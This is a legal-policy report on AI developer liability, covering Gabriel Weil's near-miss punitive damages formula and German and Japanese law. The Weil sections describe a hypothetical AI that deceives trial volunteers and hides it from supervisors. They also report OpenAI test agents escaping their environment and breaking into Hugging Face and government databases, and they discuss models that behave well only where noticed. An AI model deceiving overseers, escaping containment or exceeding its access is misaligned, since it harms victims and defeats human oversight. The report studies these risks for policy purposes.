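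A developer that knows it is taking a serious risk should expect a higher chance of punitive damages than the average defendant faces. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that losing in court would bring punitive damages equal to compensation, the safeguards save it $200 million in expected damages, so it breaks even. If it thinks the chance is higher, it buys them. An executive who has just read the engineers' warning about unexplained behaviour might well put the chance above 20%, particularly in California. Compensation-only liability would give the executive no such reason to buy the safeguards.

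The 5% figure comes from trials, so it excludes whatever the threat of punitive damages adds to settlements. It also covers all civil cases, and the rate for AI developers could be quite different once juries start deciding the chatbot suits. But a developer that overlooks a danger through ordinary carelessness would normally owe only compensation in an American court, as it would in Germany or Japan.

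## Charging developers for disasters that nearly happened

Punitive damages can't deter a $50 billion accident if the accident would bankrupt the developer. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes collecting damages earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that was avoided. At that point, the developer can still pay and the courts still function.

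Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it tricks and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes 100 people ill, each with losses of $100,000, so compensation comes to $10 million. Suppose the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each of the 100 claimants would get $20 million in punitive damages. The company presumably thought its system was honest, and it was lucky that the system's goal was limited to finishing a drug trial.

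Under Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier, a company also pays for the harm it does to people who never collect damages. Weil would add a charge for harm the company could have caused but didn't.

### The formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for one claimant's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- N is the expected harm from the developer's conduct that nobody could ever collect for, because it would bankrupt the developer or stop the courts from working.
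- CP is the claimant's own compensatory damages.
- CT is the total harm that the developer could expect to cause and be able to pay for.
- EP is the elasticity of the uncollectable risk with respect to the claimant's injury, meaning how far precautions against that injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the claimant's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
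- EA is the average elasticity for all the harms the developer can pay for.

In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion and each claimant has suffered a hundredth of the total harm. All the injuries are of the same kind, so EP/EA is 1 and the formula gives $20 million.

The elasticities determine which accidents bring punitive damages. Suppose a model has two faults, each with a 5% chance a year of causing a $100 million accident. One makes the model deceive its supervisors, and the other makes it misread invoices. Only the first is related to catastrophic risk. If juries added $3.5 billion in punitive damages to every accident, the developer could save an expected $175 million a year by fixing the invoice fault, without reducing the risk of catastrophe. With elasticities of 1 for deception and 0 for invoices, the average is 0.5, so an accident caused by deception brings $7 billion in punitive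 damages and an invoice accident brings none. The developer can then reduce its punitive damages only by addressing the deception.

### A $100 million accident

Suppose the weakness that could cause the $50 billion accident in the running example also causes smaller accidents costing $100 million each. The safeguards cut the yearly chance of a small accident from 10% to 4%, the same 60% reduction as for the large one. The developer has $15 billion in assets, so $35 billion of the harm from the large accident would go unpaid. The expected unpaid harm is $350 million a year without the safeguards and $140 million with them, and nobody charges the developer for the $210 million difference.

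Without the safeguards, N is $350 million, CP is $100 million and CT is 10% of $100 million, or $10 million. There is only one kind of small accident, so EP/EA is 1 and

S = $350 million × (100/10) × 1 = $3.5 billion.

With the safeguards, N and CT both fall by 60%. The award is still $3.5 billion, but the developer expects to pay it less often.

Under strict liability, the safeguards already save the developer $90 million a year on the large accident and $6 million in compensation for small ones, and near-miss damages increase those savings.

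| Punitive damages for each small accident | Ratio to compensation | What the safeguards save the developer each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $96 million |
| $100 million | 1:1 | $102 million |
| $900 million | 9:1 | $150 million |
| $1.73 billion | about 17:1 | $200 million |
| $3.5 billion | 35:1 | $306 million |

Under the full award, the safeguards save the developer $306 million. They save society the same amount when small accidents are included, so the developer has exactly the right incentive. But at nine times compensation, roughly the most the Supreme Court usually allows, the safeguards save the developer only $150 million and cost $200 million, so it doesn't buy them.

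Negligence would do better here if courts never made mistakes. A careless developer would expect to pay $250 million a year even with the nine-to-one limit, so it would buy the safeguards. If courts excused it for the 40% of accidents that would have happened even with the safeguards, its expected payment would fall back to $150 million.

Courts would also have to measure CT carefully. The formula uses expected harm, but Weil suggests that courts could add up the harm the system has actually done, since the developer will probably withdraw it after a failure. In the example, that would make CT $100 million and the award only $350 million. The developer would then expect to pay $35 million a year for a $350 million risk. The clinical trial has the same problem, because $2 billion is the right total only if such a lawsuit was certain.

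When the possible catastrophe is very large, near-miss damages can also be too large to collect. If the large accident would kill a million people, N is about $91 billion a year and each small accident calls for $910 billion. No developer could pay that, but the threat would still strengthen the incentive to take precautions. Small accidents are ten times as likely as the large one, so owners with $300 billion to lose would have that money at risk ten times as often. Precautions that cut both risks by 60% would be worth at least $18 billion a year to them, up from $1.8 billion, so they would accept the $5 billion precaution they previously refused. The drawback is that a $100 million accident could destroy one of the world's most valuable companies, and few courts would want to be responsible for that.

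### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on 16 July. According to Cameron's *The five-day gap*, it contained the attack, rebuilt the affected systems, replaced its credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police. It didn't know whose models were responsible until OpenAI came forward on 21 July.

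A court could award compensation for costs like these. The data taken mattered much less. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, describes it as answers to a test of the models' own abilities, but adds that more sensitive targets are easy to imagine. An AI policy expert quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) called the intrusion "a clear warning shot".

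Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that OpenAI had not publicly committed to either, and that Hugging Face had not sued. The computing power was meant for future defences, so the $100 million doesn't measure what Hugging Face lost.

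If Hugging Face sued under Weil's rule, the court would first have to estimate N. It would ask how likely a catastrophe was before the test, given what OpenAI knew or should have known. Suppose, using invented figures, that Hugging Face lost $5 million and was the only victim, that some such incident was almost certain, and that the catastrophe would have cost $1 trillion. Punitive damages would be $1 million if the court put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, and $1 billion if it put the chance at one in a thousand. Experts could disagree by that much in good faith. The nine-to-one limit would cap the award at $45 million, which is the right amount if the chance was about 1 in 22,000.

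Weil suggests testing the model to narrow this range. For each route to catastrophe, evaluators would estimate whether the model could have followed it and, if so, how likely it was to do so. Adding up the expected harm from these routes gives a minimum for N, since the evaluators may have missed others.

OpenAI could argue that its agents only wanted the answers to a test and had no reason to attack a hospital. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil accepts that a company may not have risked much if it was justifiably confident that its system had narrow goals, but he doubts that many companies could show this. OpenAI was apparently slow to notice the intrusion, which would make it harder for the company to claim that it understood what its agents would do.

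The court would also need the elasticities. The Next Web reported that some security researchers blamed OpenAI for setting up the test environment badly. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face and reduced the risk of other escapes during testing, but it would do little about a model that became dangerous after release. If most of the catastrophic risk came after release, the court should attach a smaller share of the punitive damages to Hugging Face's claim.

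Other victims would complicate the division further. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began the state's own suit over the incident, alleges that OpenAI's agents also got into foreign government databases containing health information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each intrusion led to a separate lawsuit, the courts would have to avoid charging OpenAI several times for the same catastrophe.

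### Getting it past the courts

Weil wants courts to award near-miss damages even without the malice or recklessness that American courts usually require for punitive damages. Trout objects that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages, might violate the constitutional right to due process, and would require a major change across all of tort law, not just in AI cases.

Weil replies that the change fits one of the main purposes of punitive damages, deterring conduct that compensation alone would not deter. He also argues that state courts have the power to make it. A statute announcing the rule in advance might satisfy the Supreme Court's concern that companies should know what penalties they face. But it might not overcome the Court's limits on the ratio of punitive damages to compensation, and the clinical trial award is 200 times compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams*,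 the Court also barred juries from punishing a company for harm to people outside the case, and that group includes nearly everyone a catastrophe would have killed.

Weil doesn't expect judges to adopt the idea on their own. He told Filan that they hadn't followed Polinsky and Shavell, who are far more prestigious than he is. He puts more hope in legislatures, though he admits they almost never pass laws making it easier to sue. He thinks this could change if politicians become alarmed enough about AI to consider banning some models, because making developers pay for the risks they create would then look moderate.

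Legislation could also address the oddity of paying $20 million to someone who lost $100,000. Weil suggests putting part of the money into an AI safety fund, though this could discourage claims in the same way as the shares that Georgia and Oregon take.

### Estimating remote risks

Trout expects courts to improvise their risk estimates, which would vary widely and ignore much of what experts know. Weil answers that regulators have to estimate the same risks, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict to be, and they do so before anyone has seen the system fail. He adds that juries don't need to be right every time, because developers respond to what they expect to pay, and random errors in both directions should cancel out.

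Seeing the failure may help less than Weil hopes. He wants N to reflect only what the developer knew or should have known when it deployed the system, so the failure is useful mainly as evidence of that. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, reject a tax on AI risk because nobody can measure the risk in advance. But a jury would have to work out, years later, what a reasonable advance measurement would have been.

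Errors in the estimates also don't cancel out if the law corrects only the high ones. Under a nine-to-one limit, a judge will reduce an award based on an estimate that is far too high but leave in place an award based on one that is far too low, so developers would pay too little on average. Jurors might not follow the formula at all, since mock jurors in earlier experiments didn't award more when wrongdoing was harder to discover.

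A simpler rule would require less guesswork from juries. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a fixed formula that sets punitive damages according to how many danger signs on a checklist the system shows. Weil finds this arbitrary because it gives every sign equal weight and because many of the signs are matters of degree. For example, a system might be only slightly able to improve itself. But he would accept a fixed formula in a statute if researchers found one that tracked the risk well and was easier to apply than his own formula.

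### Suppressing the small accidents

A developer might prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it could train its model to behave well wherever victims would notice but not fix whatever makes the model dangerous.

Weil's formula partly guards against this. Suppose the developer halves the chance of a small accident, from 10% to 5%, but the chance of the $50 billion accident stays at 1%. CT halves, so punitive damages for each small accident double to $7 billion and the developer still expects to pay $350 million a year. But if it eliminates small accidents, it pays no punitive damages and the catastrophic risk is as large as before. Weil told Filan that this worries him, though he sees no strong reason to think it likely.

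A constitutional limit on punitive damages would make suppression more attractive, because even partial suppression would save the developer money. If the award can't rise above $900 million, halving the number of small accidents halves the expected punitive damages, from $90 million to $45 million a year.

Trout thinks developers might not respond to near-miss damages by spending on safety at all. They could infer only very indirectly from the damages which dangers to reduce, and they might consider good lawyers a safer investment. This is one reason Trout prefers compulsory fees, which the government could tie to specified risks.

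### Dangers that give no warning

Courts can award near-miss damages only after a near miss. Weil doesn't think there have to be many near misses, as long as developers expect that a dangerous system would probably cause at least one before a catastrophe. If the threat of damages worked perfectly, there might be none, because developers would have prevented them. But he concedes in *The limits of liability* (Weil 2024) that the method fails for dangers that are unlikely to come with a warning.

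In the example, suppose the yearly chance of a small accident is 0.1% without the safeguards and 0.04% with them. Under the formula, the developer would then owe $350 billion for each small accident, but it has only $15 billion. Even if every small accident bankrupted it, the safeguards would save it only another $9 million a year, much less than the $210 million it should be charged.

Filan raised the case of an AI system capable enough to do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that such a system, or a slightly different version of it, might still make a failed attempt. The Hugging Face intrusion gives Weil some support, since those agents were capable enough to break into another company but were still caught. A system that waited until it was confident of success would cause no such incidents beforehand, so a long list of small incidents can't rule out this danger.

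### Other countries and new bills

German and Japanese courts almost certainly couldn't adopt Weil's idea without legislation. Without it, each person in the clinical trial would get $100,000 in compensation, however close the system had come to causing a catastrophe. Weil told Filan that the goal should be the same everywhere but the legal changes needed would vary, and he invited experts on other legal systems to work them out. A German or Japanese legislature might find it easier to charge developers a fine or fee for near misses than to introduce punitive damages. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, though *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules.

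In the United States, bills that Weil has worked on leave out near-miss damages. The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, another interview with him, mentions his work on legislation in Rhode Island and New York. Rhode Island legislators introduced bills in 2025 to make developers liable for harm to people who weren't using their systems, and tried again with *H 8052* (2026).

Under the 2026 bill, a developer is liable, however careful it was, if its system does something that would be negligent or unlawful for a person to do. It isn't liable if the system met the standard of care for a human doing the same job, or if the user or a company that modified the system intended the conduct or caused it through negligence. A company in Hugging Face's position could probably recover its losses under this rule, but the bill adds no damages for harm that might have happened. The Rhode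 Island Business Coalition (2026) opposed the bill in March, and BillTrack50's *RI H8052* still listed it as in committee in April.

The advocacy group Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), takes almost the opposite approach to Weil's. It would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable only after a catastrophe, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. In the running example, it would cover the $50 billion accident, where the developer can pay for less than a third of the damage. It wouldn't cover a $100 million accident unless the accident also killed or seriously injured enough people or badly disrupted critical infrastructure.

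An Illinois bill introduced in February 2026 would instead reduce liability for catastrophes. OpenAI supports the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would protect developers that had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Liability would give a qualifying developer no reason to prevent the $50 billion accident, even if the developer could afford to pay for all of it.

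Attacks by AI agents have since increased interest in liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that US senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for companies that make or use advanced models. No legislature appears to have authorized damages for near misses, and at the end of October Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) was still calling for changes in the law.

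## Germany: full compensation under European product rules

A German court can't make an AI developer pay punitive damages, or any damages for a disaster that only nearly happened. Section 249 of the Civil Code requires whoever owes damages to restore the situation that would exist if the harm had not occurred, usually by paying for the restoration. If a household robot floods a flat in Cologne, the liable company owes the tenant the cost of drying the walls and replacing the carpet.

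Section 249 determines how much a company owes, but whether it owes anything depends mainly on section 823, which covers intentional or careless injury to someone's life, body, health, freedom, property or similar rights. Manufacturers have a harder time under this negligence rule than most defendants. In 1968 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, heard the case of a farmer whose hens had died after a vet gave them contaminated vaccine. It ruled that once a claimant has shown that a product left the factory defective, the manufacturer must prove that it was not careless. Since 1990 a separate Product Liability Act has also made manufacturers strictly liable for certain kinds of harm from defective products.

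### What a death or injury costs

German courts award medical costs, lost earnings and lost support for dependants in full, but they award little for grief and nothing for the loss of life itself. Close relatives have been able to claim for bereavement since 2017, and courts use about €10,000 per person as a guideline. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner, killing the other 149 people on board. The airline's parent, Lufthansa, offered €25,000 for each victim's suffering and €10,000 to each close relative, on top of financial losses. By comparison, the US government's September 11 victims' fund paid an average of about $2.1 million per death.

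Juries can award much more. Tesla's one-third share of the compensation for the 22-year-old woman killed in the Autopilot crash was $19.5 million. If she had died in Germany with no dependants, her parents would probably have received less than €50,000, including the funeral. But they could have collected all of it from Tesla, because German law lets a victim claim the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers.

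Severe injuries cost more than deaths. In 2021 a court in Limburg awarded €1 million for the pain and suffering of a small child left with brain damage after choking in hospital, one of the highest such awards in German history. The defendant must also pay for lifetime care, which can cost millions. The six people burned in the General Motors case were awarded an average of about $18 million each in compensation. A German developer sued over a similar fire might pay a few million euros for each survivor and very little for anyone who died at once.

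If the $50 billion accident in the running example happened in Germany, with 2,750 deaths again making up half the harm and payments averaging $200,000 per death, the deaths would cost the developer $550 million instead of $25 billion. Even if it could afford to pay every other loss in full, it would pay about $25.6 billion, or 51% of the harm. The safeguards would save it about $153 million a year under strict liability, less than their $200 million cost, but about $256 million under negligence, so it would buy them only under negligence.

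### Why German courts refuse punitive damages

The leading decision dates from 1992. A Californian court had ordered a man to pay $750,260 to a boy he had sexually abused, including $400,000 in punitive damages. The man had moved to Germany, so the claimant sought to enforce the judgment there. The Federal Court of Justice enforced $350,260 of it, including $200,000 for anxiety and suffering, far more than a German court would have awarded. The court refused to enforce the punitive part, reasoning that civil damages exist to compensate for a loss, and that punishment belongs to the state and to criminal courts, where defendants have stronger procedural protection.

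The court said that an award labelled punitive might still be enforceable to the extent that it made up for losses that are hard to prove, or took away profits from the wrongdoing. German courts might therefore be somewhat receptive to Calandrillo's argument that punitive damages can stand in for uncounted losses. They probably wouldn't accept Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier, because it pays one claimant for harm done to others. The decision gives American developers limited protection, since most of their assets are in the United States, where a punitive award remains enforceable.

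### Where deterrence comes in anyway

German courts do consider deterrence in some privacy cases. After the magazine *Bunte* printed an invented interview with Princess Caroline of Monaco, a Hamburg court awarded her DM 30,000. In 1994 the Federal Court of Justice found this too low. It held that a publisher that deliberately invades someone's privacy to sell more copies should pay enough for the award to be a real deterrent, and that the publisher's profit should influence the amount. The Hamburg court then raised the award to DM 180,000.

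The same reasoning could apply to a company that sold fake intimate conversations with a real actress, but hardly to a developer whose model defamed her through an unnoticed fault, because the 1994 ruling was about deliberate exploitation for profit. These claims can also lapse when the victim dies. In 2017 a Cologne court awarded former chancellor Helmut Kohl €1 million over a book that used his confidential conversations, but he died before the judgment became final, and the courts held that his heir couldn't collect the money.

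In a few other areas, German law takes away a wrongdoer's profit. Copyright owners can claim what an infringer earned, and consumer associations can sue for profits from deliberate unfair competition, although that money goes to the federal treasury. Neither remedy would help much against a developer that saved $200 million by leaving out safeguards and then caused a blackout.

### The new product liability law

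EU Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985 and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The Bundestag, Germany's lower house, scheduled its vote on the act that does this in Germany for 8 October, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. A press release the next day, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that the act had passed. It applies from 9 December, as Nicolas (2026) reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* on the technology site ifun.de, so courts have yet to interpret it.

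The government set out the new rules in February in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026). The bill treats software, expressly including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The only exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people may expect. Courts must consider, among other things, how a product's ability to keep learning affects it. They normally judge the product as it was when it went on the market, but if the manufacturer can still update it after that, they judge it as it was when it left the manufacturer's control. This should matter a good deal for AI, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers may never give up control. If the developer learns in March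 that the model helps people make poison and does nothing, it can't argue in June that the model seemed safe when it launched in January.

The bill also makes it harder to shift risk onto a smaller company. If a startup builds a developer's model into its product and a fault in the model injures someone, both companies are liable for the full amount. The developer is not liable if the fault came from the startup's design or instructions. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or its authorised representative in the EU is liable too. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives an example of the alternative, in which a Southeast Asian company builds a medical chatbot on an American open model and the American developer's responsibility remains unsettled.

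### Evidence and presumptions

Claimants in Germany have traditionally had much less access to a company's internal documents than claimants in the United States have. Under the bill, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the company disobeys, the court presumes that the product was defective.

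The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet binding safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It presumes that a proven defect caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. A company can rebut these presumptions. Judges might draw some of these inferences anyway. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data.

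The effect on incentives could be large. In the running example, a strictly liable developer would buy the safeguards if easier proof made it pay for 70% of the harm instead of half. Nobody knows whether the new rules will have an effect close to this. They apply only after the victim has sued, and only to evidence the developer already has, so a company that never investigated a strange test result has little to hand over.

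The DIHK, which represents the German chambers of commerce, objects in *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that the disclosure rules contradict basic principles of German civil procedure, force companies to keep elaborate records and endanger trade secrets. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin who advised the Bundestag, replies in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des Sachverständigen Prof. Dr. Gerhard Wagner* (2026) that such general complaints come too late, because Germany has to implement the directive and can't correct it. He would extend access to evidence to other kinds of civil case and let courts examine trade secrets in closed proceedings.

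### The end of the €85 million ceiling

The old Act capped a manufacturer's strict liability for deaths and injuries at €85 million in total for all products with the same defect. The new one removes this cap, according to the bill's explanatory notes and the law firm Reed Smith. The cap never applied to liability under section 823, so a careless manufacturer could already owe more.

Removing the old liability limit changes little in the running example. Strict liability for 2,750 deaths rises from about $100 million to $550 million, which adds less than $3 million a year to what the safeguards save. Removing the limit matters more for injuries. If an accident left 2,000 people needing care costing €3 million each, the developer would owe €6 billion, about 70 times the old limit.

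The old Act, including its ceiling, continues to apply to products that reached the market by 8 December 2026. Most AI models in use therefore start out under the old rules, and lawyers disagree about whether those rules cover pure software. The directive's preamble suggests that a substantial update counts as a new product, so the share of models under the old rules should fall fairly quickly as developers update or replace them.

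### What strict liability still leaves out

The new Act covers more kinds of loss than the old one, but it still leaves many to negligence under the Civil Code.

| Loss | New Product Liability Act | Section 823, if the developer was careless |
|---|---|---|
| Death, injury and diagnosed mental illness | Covered | Covered |
| Injury from a chatbot's wrong advice | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Damage to private property | Covered | Covered |
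| Damage to property used only for business | Not covered | Covered |
| Loss of private data | Covered | Disputed |
| Harm to privacy or reputation | Not covered | Covered |
| Purely financial loss | Not covered | Generally not covered |

The Act doesn't cover damage to business property. Wagner imagines a defective product causing a crash that damages a family car and a delivery van. The car's owner can sue under the Act, but the van's owner can't. Wagner calls this absurd, though he doubts that EU law would let Germany change it.

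The exclusion of wrong advice goes back to a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. An Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because information isn't a product. The new directive's preamble keeps this rule. Wagner concludes that a chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice would also fall outside the Act, even if it makes someone ill. He approves of the exclusion because he thinks product liability is badly suited to weighing free speech against other rights.

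This could exclude much of what the suits against OpenAI are about. A bereaved German family might argue that the defect was in the software's design, such as a failure to interrupt a long conversation about suicide, and that the words were only the result. The bill's wording allows this argument, but a developer could make a good reply by citing the horseradish case.

Manufacturers also keep the "development risk" defence, which excuses them if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of science and technology at the relevant time. Wagner knows of no manufacturer that has used it successfully in about 40 years. AI could change this, because even experts often can't predict what a new model will do. But a developer whose engineers saw unexplained behaviour before the launch could hardly claim that nobody could have discovered the problem. If the developer kept control of the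 model after the launch, the relevant time would also be later, so the test would include what researchers had learned since.

Some injuries may appear too late for victims to claim compensation. Claims expire ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. By comparison, DuPont's 2017 settlement came 33 years after its executives decided to keep polluting.

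### The AI Liability Directive that never came

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims under national negligence law rather than product liability. It would have let claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's carelessness caused what the system did. In early 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

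Wagner thinks dropping it was right. But the owner of the delivery van, or a person whom a chatbot falsely called a criminal, now has to rely on section 823 without the new Act's help with evidence and causation. These claims most need that help because they also require proof of fault.

### Suing in groups

Since October 2023, associations in Germany have been able to bring representative actions that win payment for consumers. These associations may take no more than 5% of their funding from businesses. Associations approved in other EU countries can also sue. The case must potentially affect at least 50 consumers, and their claims must be essentially alike. Consumers and very small businesses must sign up within three weeks after the final hearing at the latest. If the association wins, the court can order the company to pay a total sum, which an administrator divides among those who signed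 up.

Associations have mainly used the new procedure to challenge prices. In September 2026 ifun.de reported actions against Netflix, Apple TV and the streaming service WOW over higher subscription fees. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations has also sued Meta over a leak of Facebook users' data, but through a model declaratory action, an older type of suit that settles common legal questions without awarding money. In a related case in 2024, the Federal Court of Justice suggested that compensation for loss of control over one's data alone might be about €100. The leak affected about six million Germans, so Meta would owe about €600 million if everyone collected that amount, but far fewer will sign up.

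The medical technology association BVMed (2026) expects the combination of the new product rules, the representative action and outside funding of lawsuits to lead to more mass claims. The increase may be smaller than it fears, because a funder can take at most 10% of what the company pays and the association bringing the action keeps nothing, so neither has the financial motive of an American class action lawyer. A representative action would suit 200,000 people whose photos an AI agent had deleted through the same error. If restoring them cost €50 per person and everyone joined, the developer would pay €10 million. Like an American class action, it wouldn't suit people harmed by months of chatbot conversations that differed from person to person.

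### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In September 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests. Volkswagen had sold these cars in both Germany and the United States, so the case is a useful comparison, although it predates the representative action.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
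| Cars affected | About 555,000 | About 2.4 million |
| Main group procedure | Class action, with owners included unless they opted out | Model declaratory action, which owners had to join |
| Main settlement | June 2016 | February 2020 |
| Typical result for an owner | Buyback at the car's value before the scandal, or a repair, plus roughly $5,100 to $10,000 | €1,350 to €6,257, and the owner kept the car |
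| Total for owners | More than $9.5 billion | About €830 million offered in the group settlement |

The German settlement covered only about 260,000 owners. Tens of thousands of others sued individually, and in May 2020 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that Volkswagen had deliberately harmed its customers. The owner in that case could return his used Sharan, which he had bought for €31,490, and get back about €25,600. The court deducted the rest for his use of the car. Because of this deduction, Volkswagen owed less the longer a case lasted, and an owner who had driven far enough could end up with nothing.

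The American owners' settlement contained no punitive damages. Most of the difference between American and German payouts arose because opt-out class actions covered nearly every American owner, federal regulators negotiated alongside the owners' lawyers, and the cars were harder to bring into line with strict American pollution limits, whereas German authorities accepted a software update. A German class action alone would therefore not have produced payouts as large as the American ones.

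Public authorities accounted for nearly half of what Volkswagen paid in the United States. It owed $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, about $2.9 billion for a fund to reduce pollution, $2 billion in compulsory investment in electric vehicles and about $600 million to states. These came to about $9.8 billion, compared with $9.5 billion for owners and $1.2 billion for dealers. In Germany, prosecutors in Braunschweig fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018, more than the later group settlement. Only €5 million of the fine was punishment, and the other €995 million took away the company's gains.

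Volkswagen's executives couldn't have known these figures when they chose the software, but a company planning a similar fraud today would have more to fear from the authorities than from German car owners. The closest equivalent to that threat for AI developers is the EU's power to fine them under the AI Act.

### How much the new rules change

The new Act clearly improves the position of a German whose AI-driven car crashes into a tree. The family no longer has to argue about whether software is a product, and the manufacturer risks losing the case if it withholds the data. In a very large accident, the outcome depends much more on which losses qualify for compensation. The Act also doesn't require AI developers to carry insurance, so some may still be unable to pay the damages they owe.

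Suppose the $25 billion of losses other than deaths in the German version of the $50 billion accident consists of $10 billion in injuries and private property, $10 billion in business property and $5 billion in purely financial loss. A careless developer owes everything except the purely financial loss, or about $20.6 billion including the deaths, which gives it an expected cost of about $206 million a year. If courts regard a model with the safeguards as free of defects, buying them removes this liability and leaves the developer about $6 million a year better off after paying for them. But it would still skip them if one loss in twenty went unclaimed. If courts find the model defective even with the safeguards, the developer still expects to pay $42 million a year under the Act. The safeguards then save it only $163 million a year, which is less than they cost, so it doesn't buy them.

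## Japan: compensation, guidance and no AI fines

A developer that sells the same model in Japan faces neither the new European product rules nor the EU's fines. If its software hurts someone, the victim normally has to prove negligence under Article 709 of the Civil Code. The *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), divides such a claim into four parts. The claimant must show that the company could have foreseen the harm and failed in a duty to avoid it, that this failure infringed a right or another legally protected interest, that there was a loss, and that the failure caused the loss.

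Article 709 covers more kinds of loss than Germany's section 823. In one of METI's examples, a customer buys a service because the seller's AI agent wrongly said that a public subsidy would apply. The loss is purely financial, but the seller may still owe compensation.

Japanese courts also award more for deaths than German courts, because the heirs can claim much of what the victim would have earned. If awards average ¥70 million per death (about $480,000 at ¥145 to the dollar), the 2,750 deaths in the running example would cost the developer $1.3 billion, compared with $550 million in Germany. If the developer also paid all the other losses in full, it would owe $26.3 billion. Under negligence, the safeguards would save it $263 million a year, so it would buy them unless a quarter of the losses went unpaid.

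### Whether software is a product

The Product Liability Act makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries and property damage that defective products cause, but only if the product is a tangible, movable thing. METI concludes that a machine containing software counts as a product, but software alone does not.

Suppose a bug makes a 300 kg warehouse robot miscalculate its stopping distance and hit a worker. METI thinks a court would probably find a design defect, so the worker wouldn't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. If a similar bug in an online service injured someone, the victim would have to prove negligence.

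For machines, the Japanese Act covers damage to business property, which the German one does not. In another of METI's examples, a worker switches off a battery safeguard on the instructions of a robot's diagnostic AI, and the resulting fire destroys stock in the warehouse. The warehouse company could sue the manufacturer under the Act.

Only the Act's time limits have changed since it took effect in 1995, according to *Japan Trends and Developments* (Yamada, Komori and colleagues, 2026). The Consumer Affairs Agency has been studying the new EU directive, and there is now discussion about whether software should count as a product.

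### Why Japan refuses punitive damages

The leading decision, known as *Mansei Kogyo*, is the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment upon case of the possibility of rendering an enforcement judgment* (1997). A California court had ordered a Japanese company to pay $425,251 in compensation, about $40,000 in costs and $1,125,000 in punitive damages for fraud over a lease. When the claimant tried to collect in Japan, the courts enforced the compensation and costs, but the Supreme Court refused to enforce the punitive damages.

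The court compared punitive damages to criminal fines. It reasoned that Japanese tort law measures the victim's actual loss and makes the wrongdoer pay for it. This may also deter others, but the court called that a "reflective and secondary effect" and said that Japan leaves punishment and deterrence to criminal and administrative sanctions. Awarding the victim extra money for those purposes therefore conflicts with the basic principles of Japanese tort law.

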